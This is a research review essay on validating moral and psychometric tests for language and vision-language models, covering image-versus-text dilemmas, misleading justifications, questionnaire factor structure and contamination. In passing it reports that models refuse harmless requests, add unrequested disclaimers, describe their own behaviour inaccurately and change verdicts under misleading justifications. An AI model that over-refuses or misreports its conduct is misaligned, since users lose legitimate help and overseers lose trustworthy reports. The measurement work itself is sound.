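Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so researchers can give one model the same dilemma in both media. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, writing eight variants of each of 23 dilemmas. The variants differed in whether the harm required direct force, whether it was a means or a side effect, and whether the person deciding would benefit. A program drew each scene in the style of a simple video game and printed the full dilemma inside the image.

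This produced 84,240 items. In 2,105 of them, only the number of lives saved and lost varied. Another 71,895 varied one feature of the characters at a time, such as age or profession. The remaining 10,240 were versions of the trolley problem that varied numbers, race, gender and profession together.

Models answered yes or no in three conditions. In the text condition, they read the typed dilemma. In the caption condition, they first described the image and copied out the words in it, then answered from what they had written. In the image condition, they received the image and the instruction to answer yes or no. Yang and colleagues attribute differences between the text and caption conditions to the added context, and differences between the caption and image conditions to visual processing.

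The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B, LLaVA 1.6 34B, and Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B. Most models responded to the number of lives at stake when given text or captions. The next table shows approximately how often two of the models chose to act when that number was lowest and highest.

| | Save 1 by killing 10 | Save 10 by killing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, text | 10% | 60% |
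| Llama 3.2 90B, image | 30–35% | 30–35% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B, text | about 10% | about 10% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B, image | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When the dilemmas were shown as images instead of text, Llama's answers stopped depending on the numbers, which is a change in the loading in the measurement model. The larger Qwen model changed less than the smaller one, and Gemini stayed about as sensitive to the numbers as it was with text.

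Yang and colleagues present LLaVA as the most extreme case of the same problem, but their appendix reports that its responses barely varied with the numbers in any of the three conditions, so it had little sensitivity to lose. Its usual answer did change, from no to yes.

Images also changed how models responded to other features of the dilemmas. The table below gives two effects in log-odds, where a negative number means the feature made the model less likely to act.

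| Feature | Model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is a means of saving others | Llama 3.2 90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| The person deciding benefits | LLaVA 1.6 34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

An effect of −0.42 lowers a 50 percent chance of acting to about 40 percent, and an effect of +0.46 raises it to about 61 percent, so LLaVA's shift is considerable. Llama's final effect of +0.06 raises the chance by less than two percentage points, so in images it mostly stopped distinguishing harm as a means from harm as a side effect.

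When the dilemmas were presented as text, the models favoured humans over animals, young people over old ones, civilians over criminals, women over men and the poor over the rich. Nearly all these preferences shrank towards zero when the dilemmas were presented as images. Yang and colleagues treat this as a decline in moral reasoning. That is a fair description of the weaker preference for humans over animals, but many people would consider a weaker preference for women over men an improvement.

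For the trolley items that varied several things at once, Yang and colleagues trained a second program to predict each model's answers and measured how much each feature contributed. For the smaller Qwen model, the share due to the characters' features rose from 58 percent with captions to 95 percent with images, while the share due to numbers fell from about 22 percent to under 5. They conclude that images amplify demographic bias, but these are shares of a total, so the characters' share would rise if numbers stopped mattering, even if the characters' own influence stayed the same. The shrinking preferences in the other set of items suggest that images may have weakened the influence of both.

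### Do images make models more intuitive?

Yang and colleagues interpret their results using a theory that divides human thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. They argue that images trigger something like intuition in models, and that this overrides the more careful reasoning the models show with text.

The direction of the results does not fit this theory well. In the version that Yang and colleagues cite, emotional intuition makes people refuse to harm someone directly, and deliberation makes them accept harm that saves more lives. If images triggered intuition, models should have refused more often. Instead, LLaVA agreed to nearly everything, including killing ten people to save one, which neither intuition nor deliberation would lead to. A general habit of answering yes to questions about images would explain this better, and asking the model whether to leave the button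 alone would test for that habit.

A simpler explanation for Llama's results is that models give less weight to words inside an image than to typed words. The avatars in the images show species, age and profession, but wealth, health and education appear only in the printed words. If images worked by making people's looks more striking, preferences based on features the avatars don't show would have been less likely to fade. But preferences collapsed for nearly all the features.

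When Yang and colleagues asked the models to copy out the words, the copies matched the original by 95 percent or more on the items about numbers, so illegible print is not the reason for those results. On the trolley items that varied several features, the match was 84 percent for Llama and 67 percent for GPT-4o-mini, partly because models sometimes refused to copy the text. A model can also copy a number correctly and still give it little weight when answering a different question.

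The images also contain information that the typed text lacks. A sentence about "six humans" becomes six figures with a particular skin colour on a randomly chosen background. Yang and colleagues gave all the characters in an item the same colour, which prevents a preference for one group over the other. The scenery and layout still vary, though, and could distract a model even if it reads every word.

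The text can be missing information too. One published example, about a terrorist, is supposed to weigh one life against one other, but the text mentions only "a crowd". So the text and image versions don't give the same facts, though the paper claims they always describe the same situation. This flaw should make models look less sensitive to numbers in text, so it can't explain why they were less sensitive in images.

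Yang and colleagues checked whether the images conveyed the intended moral topics by having Gemini describe them and then analysing the words it used. But Gemini could read the dilemma printed in each image, so a description full of words such as "law" and "duty" doesn't show that the drawing itself conveyed authority.

In the caption condition, the instructions told models to describe the consequences and the moral conflict, so they wrote an analysis of the dilemma before answering. In the image condition, they had to answer immediately. The difference between the two conditions therefore includes the benefit of writing an analysis first. Models did well with typed text without this step, but they may need it more when they have to extract the dilemma from an image.

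Yang and colleagues also argue that images bypass safety training, citing the fact that Gemini refused less often when given images. Its refusal rate fell from 1.06 to 0.51 percent on one set of items and from 0.55 to 0.06 percent on another. Changes this small cannot explain large shifts in verdicts. They had also turned down Gemini's adjustable safety filters. Gemini's response to numbers also changed less than any other model's.

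Two more conditions would separate the main explanations.

| | No scene | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma typed in the prompt | Yang and colleagues' text condition | Typed dilemma with the drawing attached |
| Dilemma printed inside the image | Printed words on a blank background | Yang and colleagues' image condition |

If Llama's answers stopped depending on the numbers when the words were shown as an image with a blank background, the scene could not be the cause. If this happened only when a drawing accompanied the dilemma, whether the words were typed or printed in the image, the scene would be distracting the model. Adding an unrelated picture, such as a bowl of fruit, would show whether the content of the scene mattered or any picture had the same effect. The models should also be asked how many people each option would kill, since a model that gets this wrong has not understood the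 dilemma.

### Typed words and words in pictures

A separate experiment supports the view that typed words have more influence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested 23 vision-language models on Moralise, a collection of image-and-text pairs with moral judgments from human experts. They tried to change the models' verdicts with misleading justifications, either typed in the prompt or printed on the image. In a case about separating refugees from their children, for example, the justification was that a refugee was a criminal for stealing.

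| Change to the item | Verdicts changed, average of 23 models |
|---|---|
| Misleading justification typed in the prompt | 42.5% |
| Misleading justification printed on the image | 24.7% |
| Tick or cross added to the image | 12.5% |

These figures average the three moral domains in the collection with equal weight. The typed justification changed more verdicts than the printed one in all 23 models. The gap was largest in some older models, which may have had trouble reading print in images. LLaVA 1.5 7B changed about 41 percent of its verdicts after typed justifications and fewer than 4 percent after printed ones. But the gap was also large in newer models such as InternVL3.5 14B, which changed 63 percent of its verdicts after typed justifications and 29 percent after printed ones.

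Liu and colleagues count every changed verdict as a failure because they consider the moral situation unchanged. That assumption is debatable for the justifications, some of which contain claims about the people in the story, but much more plausible for a green tick or a red cross, which gives no information about what anyone did. These symbols changed about a quarter of the verdicts of the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model and only about 6 percent of those of its 32-billion-parameter version.

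Liu and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to text than to images. Their textual changes also included putting words at the start of a model's reply and disagreeing with it for up to five turns, which changed around 60 percent of verdicts. Neither has a visual counterpart, so including them exaggerates the difference between media. The fairest comparison is between the textual and visual forms of the misleading justification.

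### Turning vignettes into scenes with speech bubbles

Converting a written test into pictures can also leave its most important facts in words. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the 116 Moral Foundations Vignettes, short descriptions of moral violations that psychologists had written for people. GPT-4o wrote ten versions of each with new characters and locations, for a total of 1,160 scenarios. An image generator drew the setting, and GPT-4o wrote a line for the main character's speech bubble. Three people then voted on which combination of picture and line best fitted each scenario.

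Suppose a vignette describes a boy mocking a classmate's old shoes. The new item might show two boys in a school corridor, one of them saying, "Did you find those in a bin?" The respondent has to infer the mockery from the picture and the remark. The remark also reveals something about the boy's attitude, which the original sentence left open. Yan and colleagues intended the dialogue to convey motives and emotions, so people's ratings of the original vignettes may not apply to the new scenes.

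In one of the benchmark's tasks, models decide whether the behaviour in a picture is wrong. To create acceptable versions for comparison, Yan and colleagues kept the picture and replaced only the words in the speech bubble. The boy in the corridor might now say, "I like your shoes." A model could therefore tell the two versions apart by reading only the speech bubble.

The larger InternVL3 model, with 38 billion parameters, was right 66.5 percent of the time on this task, where guessing would give about 50 percent. The score doesn't show whether its errors came from misreading the bubble, misunderstanding the scene or judging the behaviour differently from people. Comparing the model's answers when given the original sentence, the typed remark alone and the full picture would help separate these causes.

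### Recording whether people relied on the words or the picture

Park and colleagues tried to identify the source of each judgment directly. They paired 8,444 generated images with 21,977 written actions, usually several to an image. Three people rated how acceptable each action was in the setting shown, from 1 to 5, and reported whether they had relied mainly on the text, the image or both. A majority reported relying mainly on the image for 47 percent of actions, on both for 35 percent and on the text for 18 percent.

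These labels record what people believed had influenced them, which may be wrong. Park and colleagues compared the new ratings with earlier judgments of the same kinds of situation, made by other people who saw no picture. If the labels were accurate, judgments should have shifted most where people said they had relied on the image. But the shifts were broadly similar in all three groups. This is only a rough check, because the earlier judgments came from a different dataset. A better one would have some people rate each action with the image and others rate it without.

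The researchers then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models. One task used pairs of actions that shared an image and had average human ratings at least one point apart. A model had to give the higher rating to the action that people preferred, and a tie counted as half correct. The models scored between 53 and 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. Human raters scored 71.8 percent when Park and colleagues compared each one with the other two.

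Park and colleagues see these scores as evidence that models fail to combine the words with the picture. Trouble with pictures may explain part of the poor performance, but the models also did poorly at matching people's rankings on pairs in which people had judged both actions from the text. The three proprietary models scored between 56 and 69 percent on these pairs, and the open models scored around 60. The proprietary models' accuracy fell to about 40 to 44 percent on pairs where one judgment relied on the image and the other on both sources, but there were few such pairs and the margins of error were wide.

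A further test removed the evidence that a model's explanation seemed to rely on. Another model labelled the source of that evidence. If it was the image, the researchers replaced the image with a grey patch, and if it was the text, they replaced the action with a generic placeholder. The rating changed by at least one point in 31 to 44 percent of the image cases and 49 to 66 percent of the text cases.

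Park and colleagues infer that verdicts depend more on the text than the explanations suggest. But the text replacement should change more ratings even in a model that uses both sources well, because it removes the action the model is asked to rate, which covering the image does not. Replacing the image with one that reverses the human judgment would be a fairer test. In the water example, the new picture could show the same stranger slipping something into the bottle.

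The apparent conflict between these results and those of Yang and colleagues, who found that images overwhelm other considerations, may come from where the researchers put the words. Park and colleagues typed the action in the prompt, and the models relied heavily on it, whereas Yang and colleagues printed the whole dilemma inside the image, and most models became less sensitive to the dilemma's details. Both results would follow if models gave more weight to typed words than to anything in a picture, as the experiment with misleading justifications also suggests. This remains a hypothesis because the three experiments used mostly different models and tasks.

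### Spoken dilemmas

Speech keeps the words of a dilemma but adds a voice, which has an apparent age, sex, accent and mood. If the speaker's voice trembles when asking whether it is permissible to push the man, the listener may respond to that distress. Listeners also cannot reread a detail they missed, which may have added to the comprehension problems with Langdon and colleagues' recorded stories.

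In Francis and colleagues' virtual footbridge case, a voice mentioned the option of pushing, urged a quick decision and reminded participants that the choice was theirs. The people on the track also shouted. The experiment had no silent version, so the voices could have caused some of the increase in pushing.

The experiments on models described above all used text or images. Some models also accept recorded speech, and researchers could test them by comparing a typed dilemma with recordings of the same words. Several speakers should read each dilemma in a neutral tone, and one should also read it in a distressed tone. If the model's verdict on the typed version differed from its verdicts on all the neutral recordings, the change of medium would be the likely cause. If its verdicts differed only between speakers, the model would be responding to the voice.

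The model should also write out what it heard, because mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty" would change the dilemma. An accurate transcript would not rule out poor comprehension, so the researchers would also have to ask the model how many people each option kills, as with printed words in images, before treating a new verdict as a moral difference.

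## Giving psychological tests made for people to AI systems

A test can change its meaning when a new kind of respondent takes it, even if its wording stays the same. Psychologists wrote the Defining Issues Test (DIT) and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) for people and checked them on people. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that researchers validate a particular interpretation of a test's scores, so evidence from people doesn't carry over to models. Giving a human test to a model therefore adapts it, as translation would, and the adapted test needs its own evidence. Measurement invariance between people and models also presupposes that the construct exists in models at all, whereas translating a test from English to Spanish hardly raises doubts about whether the construct exists in the new respondents.

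Researchers usually also change some of the wording. Tanmay and colleagues replaced the DIT's ratings of "great" to "no" importance with numbers from 1 to 5. GPT-3 could not follow their full instructions, so they gave it a shorter prompt without the ratings.

### The claim that GPT-4 reasons like a graduate student

In 2023, Tanmay and colleagues reported that GPT-4's moral reasoning was equivalent to a typical graduate student's. They gave seven models five of the six stories from the Defining Issues Test (DIT) and four new ones. Because models may favour statements in certain positions, the researchers presented each story in 48 ways, combining eight orders of the twelve statements with all six orders of the three possible verdicts. GPT-4's P-score, which measures how highly a respondent ranks considerations of rights and principle, averaged 55.68. In earlier surveys, graduate students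 scored between 53 and 63.

To read 55.68 as a graduate student's level of moral reasoning, one has to assume that:

- the nine stories are about as difficult as the ones in the human surveys;
- GPT-4 ranked the statements for their content, not for their position or style;
- ranking principled statements highly goes with mature reasoning in models, as it is supposed to in people;
- a person and a model with equally mature reasoning would get the same score;
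- GPT-4 had not learned the stories or their scoring in training, or this made no difference.

The choice of stories affects how many models reach graduate level. One story asks whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life. Without that story, GPT-4 averaged 58.81, so it must have scored about 31 on it, not far above the 25 that random ranking gives. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT averaged 56.44 without it, which is also in the graduate range, so leaving the story out would have put two models at graduate level instead of one. Tanmay and colleagues had already left out the DIT's sixth story, about giving a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers, because most models did not answer it.

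GPT-3's result shows why the assumption about content matters. It frequently ranked the first, third, fifth and seventh statements as the most important, regardless of their content. Its P-score of 29.84 was no better than chance, but on its own would look like an ordinary human score. GPT-4 scored far enough above chance that it must have responded to something in the statements, which could have been their principles or just the elevated language people use to express principles.

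The assumption that a person and a model with equal maturity get equal scores concerns the intercept in the measurement model. Suppose that people with average maturity score 45 and that each standard deviation of maturity adds 10 points. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, which might make a model more likely to choose statements about rights and fairness, however it reasons. If this training adds 10 points, a model with average maturity scores 55, as a graduate student might. A researcher cannot tell from a single model's score whether the extra 10 points come from the training or from greater maturity.

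DeepSeek-R1's later score of 35 in English is also hard to interpret as if it were a person's score. That would mean models' moral reasoning fell from a graduate student's level to nearly a school pupil's while they improved at most other tasks. Differences in training or prompts seem a more likely explanation.

Tanmay and colleagues warn against accepting the numbers uncritically. They also ask whether models that outscore human experts should one day replace judges and jurors. A P-score could support such a decision only if it meant the same thing for models as for people, which their study did not test.

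### What counts as one respondent

Psychologists usually use factor analysis to test whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups. The method identifies answers that rise and fall together across respondents. If people who rate loyalty as important also tend to rate authority as important, the loyalty and authority items may share a factor. The analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another, and researchers have found three ways to get them from AI systems.

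| Respondents | What differs between them | What a shared factor would show |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training data, size, developer | A common dimension on which models differ |
| One model playing different personas | The character described in the prompt | Views that the model associates with one another when it imitates people |
| Repeated runs of one model | Random choice of words, and sometimes the settings | Answers that fluctuate together within that model |

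Anyone who wants to compare models should use different models, although it is hard to find enough that are independent of one another.

Researchers can create as many respondents as they like by assigning personas to a model. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised models' scores for authority and sanctity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most of the five moral foundations. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, cites a finding that models fit their moral justifications to the political identity named in a prompt. If a factor analysis of personas' answers recovered all five foundations, it would be good evidence that the model had learned how people's moral views cluster, but not that it has five separate moral concerns when nobody assigns it a persona.

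Repeated runs are the cheapest option and the easiest to misread. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave the revised MFQ to four models 100 times in each of eight languages. This yields a precise average for each model in each language, but the sample is still only four models. Lin warns that treating runs as independent participants makes results look far more certain than they are. With 25 models, for example, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.20, but counting 15 runs of each model as separate participants would shrink it to about 0.05.

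Runs also differ in whether the answers within them are related. If a researcher asks each item in a fresh conversation, a model's answer about loyalty in the seventh run is independent of its answer about authority in that run. The correlation between the two across runs should then be roughly zero, even for a questionnaire that distinguishes perfectly between models. If the researcher asks the whole questionnaire in one conversation, the answers can be related, but partly because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

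Sühr and colleagues observe that researchers have not agreed on whether a model resembles an individual, a population or something else. They accept that the answer may depend on the purpose of the evaluation but want researchers to justify their choice.

### Personality tests on repeated runs

The most detailed comparisons of people and models concern personality rather than morality. In 2023, Dorner, Sühr and two colleagues gave personality inventories to models of the time and had them answer as different personas. The inventories measure the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion. People's answers form five groups, but Sühr and colleagues report that the models' answers did not vary together in the way people's do. Some models agreed with almost any statement, including, in Lin's example, both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

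Average scores can hide a habit of agreeing with every item. Psychologists word some items in reverse and flip their scores, so that agreeing with "I am an introvert" lowers the extraversion score. If half the items on a five-point scale are reversed, a respondent who answers 5 to all of them averages (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this respondent would look quite normal. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has no reversed items, so the same habit would raise all five of its scores.

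*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 British adults' answers to two questionnaires with answers from 399 runs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 of GPT-4 and 401 of GPT-4 Turbo. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six personality traits, including honesty-humility. The other, the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, measures traits such as sadistic cruelty.

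The expected six traits fitted people's answers to the HEXACO only moderately, but an exploratory analysis grouped most items sensibly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the six-trait analysis produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. In the exploratory analysis, the main factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reversed items, which suggests the direction of the wording mattered more than the topic. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to some items never varied, so Peereboom and colleagues could not analyse them. On the dark scale, the other two models' answers had too little in common for a factor analysis.

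The models' answers did not show the same factors as people's answers, so there were no loadings to compare and the test of invariance failed at its first step. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not measure the same traits in models as in people, and that models may not have these traits at all.

The design used by Peereboom and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion. If GPT-4 resembles one person with a fixed personality, every run has the same level of each trait, and no trait factor should appear even on a valid test. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that honesty-humility should still correlate negatively with the dark traits, as it did in people (−0.33 to −0.57). In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations were positive (0.40 to 0.41). But if a model's traits never vary between runs, the correlations should be near zero, so a failure to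 find negative ones is not evidence against the test.

GPT-4's correlations were weakly negative, from −0.22 to −0.24. They offer modest support for the questionnaires at most, because the temperature settings could have produced them. Peereboom and colleagues varied the temperature from run to run, and a high temperature makes a model's less typical answers more common. This would tend to lower scores that are usually high, such as GPT-4's for honesty, and raise scores that are usually low, such as those for its dark traits. To check whether temperature had disrupted the factors, they repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure.

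The study is strongest as a warning about relying on average scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty on average, but in runs where its cruelty score was higher, its honesty-humility score tended to be higher too. That makes little sense if the scores measure what their names suggest. Someone who saw only the averages would have missed this and might have called the model dangerous.

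### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

Using different models as respondents avoids the problem of the fixed personality. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Most concern personality, emotion, thinking style or well-being, and only a few values or morality. The researchers asked each item separately, reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and looked for the combination of scores that best captured the differences between models.

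This first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance between models, and the next explained 12.0 percent. If the 45 scores had been unrelated random numbers, the largest component would have explained only about 8 percent. Thirty-two of the questionnaires, including measures of empathy, mindfulness and need for closure, had correlations with the first component of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A model's scores on all these tests may therefore depend heavily on one way of responding that is common to them.

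Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have an inner life. They told models to answer as a typical human and built a score from the items on which the models' disagreements shrank most. That score correlated at 0.864 with the component. Human raters judged 289 items for six properties. Items about inner experience tended to correlate positively with the component, and items describing socially desirable qualities tended to correlate negatively. The six properties together explained only 22.1 percent of the variation in those correlations, so most of what the component measures is still unknown.

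The 47.1 percent figure refers to the 45 summary scores, not to the answers themselves. Each summary was based on the main factor in its questionnaire, so a habit that affects every questionnaire would be especially likely to show up. People's scores for anxiety, self-esteem and well-being also overlap, and because the study had no human participants, nobody can tell how much larger the shared component is in models.

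Whether a model claims to have an inner life could still distort its moral scores. One loyalty item in the MFQ is "I am proud of my country's history". A model that denies having a country or feeling pride will rate this item low, which will lower its loyalty score even if it always sides with loyal friends in moral dilemmas.

### What is known about moral questionnaires

Factor analyses of moral questionnaires on models appear to be rare. Plisiecki and colleagues report one for the MFQ, based on the 34 models that answered every item. Their method kept two dimensions instead of the five that moral foundations theory predicts, and the larger explained about a quarter of the variation in the answers.

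Finding two dimensions in the models' answers, rather than five, is weak evidence that the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) works differently in models. With 34 respondents and 32 items, the analysis could easily miss smaller factors. People's answers do not always form five groups either, and psychologists often combine the foundations into two clusters, one of care and fairness and the other of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models' result would look rather human if their two dimensions matched these clusters, but not if the larger dimension were a general tendency to agree.

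Models' internal representations also cast doubt on some of the separate foundation scores. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how 14 models internally represent language about each foundation. Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14, while sanctity was separate from the others in 12. The study examined representations of text rather than questionnaire answers, and it does not present them as a test of the theory in people. Its results still suggest checking whether a model's loyalty and authority scores carry different information before interpreting a gap between them.

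Comparing scores with behaviour gives the most direct evidence on validity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and moral foundations designed for people. The scores correlated with one another much as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (correlation 0.47), and models that valued authority more tended to score higher on benevolent sexism (0.43).

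The same scores did not predict what models did in related tasks. For sexism and racism, some correlations with behaviour were clearly negative, so the models that behaved worst could get the best scores. For purity, the moral foundation in the main analysis, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. A researcher who looked only at the correlations between the tests would have concluded that the tests worked.

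This casts more doubt on questionnaires than on dilemmas. On the MFQ, a model describes its own priorities, and the description may be wrong. A verdict on a quarrel is already behaviour, because users ask chatbots who was at fault. But inferring from that verdict how the model would act, or what it cares about in general, raises the same problem as a questionnaire. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites a study by Nunes and colleagues in which models' stated principles differed systematically from their judgments of particular cases.

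### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaires made for people might fail to predict models' behaviour because they ask about the wrong traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The items concern behavioural style, not morality. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times and weighted the runs so that each model counted as one respondent.

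The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the same factors appeared in each half of the runs.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies by the same models to ordinary requests. For 300 of these, 151 people rated qualities such as how guarded or verbose the reply was. The table shows how the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings.

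| Factor | Correlation with human ratings | Corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of them was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain such a low correlation, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. They also agreed fairly well with ratings by other language models (0.51 on average).

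The results for single factors are less certain. With 25 models, the interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and the replies came from only 20 prompts. Still, the items were about models' own typical behaviour, so an unsuitable human vocabulary cannot explain the gap. Models' descriptions of themselves seem to be a poor guide to their behaviour.

Contreras also found that the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios written to cover the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. He used sixty scenarios, each with four possible responses. Models may therefore also rank differently on moral questionnaires and moral dilemmas.

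### Test items in training data

Models may also have been trained on the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used inventories in English. The models accurately recalled items, could convert answers into scores, and could adjust their answers to reach a specified score.

A model that can reach a target DIT score when asked does not necessarily adjust its answers to reach one when not asked. But training data that explains how psychologists score the DIT probably also includes their view that high scores are a sign of maturity. Since developers train models to make a good impression, a model may be most likely to give the answers psychologists admire, even if it isn't adjusting them to reach a particular score.

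Familiarity with the test cannot account for all of GPT-4's P-score. Tanmay and colleagues wrote four new stories, partly to avoid using ones the models might have seen, and they had to buy the original ones. Two of the original stories should have been easy if the models had simply remembered the scoring, but all six models that answered the prisoner story did poorly on it, and all seven did poorly on one about hiring a minority applicant in a prejudiced community. Recall could still have helped with the much-discussed case of Heinz and the stolen drug.

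Lin argues that familiar items can also make a test look more coherent than it is. A model trained on thousands of pages about the Big Five may give matching answers to "I am talkative" and "I am outgoing" because the two statements often appear together in text. That coherence could disappear if the items were worded in an unfamiliar way.

Peereboom and colleagues' two questionnaires allow a rough check of Lin's argument. The HEXACO-60 dates from 2009, while the dark scale appeared in December 2021, three months after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended. Both models' answers to the HEXACO had enough in common for a factor analysis, and their answers to the dark scale did not. This fits the argument, but the dark scale also includes items about enjoying cruelty, which models' answers mostly deny whether or not the items were in the training data.

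New items are not enough to make a test valid. Contreras wrote the items for his study, so the models could not have memorised them. The models' answers were highly consistent but did not match their behaviour.

### Replacing human tests or narrowing the claims

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with tests made for people and to develop AI-specific ones. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it had died.

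Their best argument is that no result of the usual comparisons could count against the claim that a model has a personality. If its average scores resemble people's, researchers can say that it has a human-like personality, and if the scores differ, that it has a different one. The DIT has the same problem, because any P-score would have placed GPT-4 somewhere between a schoolchild and a moral expert. These labels then encourage people to trust a model with decisions that they would want a mature human judge to make.

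An AI-specific test would start from the ways models differ. Sühr and colleagues suggest that some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models, and that some model traits may have no human counterpart. For morality, such a trait might be how much a model changes its verdict when a user objects. Researchers can also run experiments on models that are impossible with people, such as changing the training data and repeating the test.

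This programme has serious difficulties, some of which Sühr and colleagues raise themselves. Nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be, and models change so fast that a test calibrated on this year's models may not suit next year's. Another difficulty is that a questionnaire Contreras built around the behaviour of models predicted that behaviour hardly better than questionnaires made for people do. Choosing better traits will not help much if the test still relies on models to describe themselves.

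The alternative is to keep the human tests and claim less. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) takes this approach, giving the MFQ to models in six languages with several wordings of the prompt. It found different profiles in different languages, but it treats these only as a supplement to its analysis of the models' decisions and warns that the answers need not reflect stable values. Lin's framework supports this restraint because it requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. Describing a pattern of answers takes less evidence than claiming that a model simulates people, and much less than claiming that it reasons as they do.

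Tests made for people have the advantage of decades of human answers, which AI-specific tests lack. To find out whether a model's verdicts match human ones, researchers have to put the same questions to both. That comparison does not require the model to have a moral character. If 80 percent of people accept a sacrifice and a model always refuses it, the model disagrees with most people, whatever produced the refusal.

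Names such as "loyalty score" and "post-conventional reasoning" weaken this position because they suggest the larger claim even when a researcher disavows it. Reporting answers to single items, or giving the scores plainer names, would reduce the temptation to infer that claim.

The evidence favours Sühr and colleagues when a claim attributes a human trait or level to a model. No study described here shows that a moral test has the same loadings and intercepts in people and models, and the available comparisons with behaviour are discouraging. Their case is much weaker against claims that only describe a model's answers. For example, GPT-4's DIT result supports the claim that in 2023, on nine stories in English, it ranked statements about rights and principles well above chance and higher than the other six models did.

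## How to validate an adapted moral test

Suppose a researcher has 200 dilemmas in which a model must accept or reject a sacrifice, and she rewrites them all in plain language. The model accepts 100 sacrifices in each version, but 40 of its verdicts (20 percent) differ between the two. When she runs the same version twice, 8 percent of the verdicts change. She can take seven steps to find out what conclusions these results support.

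### Step 1: State the claim and what must stay the same

Lin's workflow for research on language models starts by classifying the claim, because researchers often collect evidence for a modest claim and then make a larger one. The researcher should also decide in advance which result would count against the claim.

| Claim about the model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| It accepts about half of such sacrifices | The average moves by more than five points |
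| It accepts the sacrifice in dilemma 17 | Its usual verdict on dilemma 17 changes |
| It accepts more sacrifices when more lives are at stake | The number of lives matters less in one version |
| It accepts more sacrifices than another model | The two models swap places |

Next, the person adapting the test lists the facts that the rewriting must not change, such as how many people are at risk, how certain the outcome is, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and which options are open. Moral theories disagree about which facts matter, and reviewers can only check the facts on the list, so it is safer to include every fact that a serious theory treats as relevant.

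### Step 2: Write the new version and have people review it

The standard advice comes from the International Test Commission, an association for psychological and educational testing. Its *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines: three on what to settle beforehand, five on developing the new version, four on confirming that it works, and two each on administration, on scoring and interpretation, and on documentation. Testers still use them, and the International Neuropsychological Society's *ITC Guidelines Neuropsychology Application* (2024) reprints them section by section with advice for neuropsychology. The Commission prepared this edition between 2005 and 2015, before researchers gave moral tests to language models, so a test for models also needs checks on random variation, refusals and software updates.

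*Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr, 2020) describes the TRAPD procedure (translation, review, adjudication, pretest and documentation). Two translators work independently, and a reviewer meets them to reconcile their versions. After the final decisions, members of the target population try out the questionnaire, and the team documents the process. Two writers could produce a plain-language version of a moral test in the same way. Where they disagree about what a sentence means, the original may be ambiguous.

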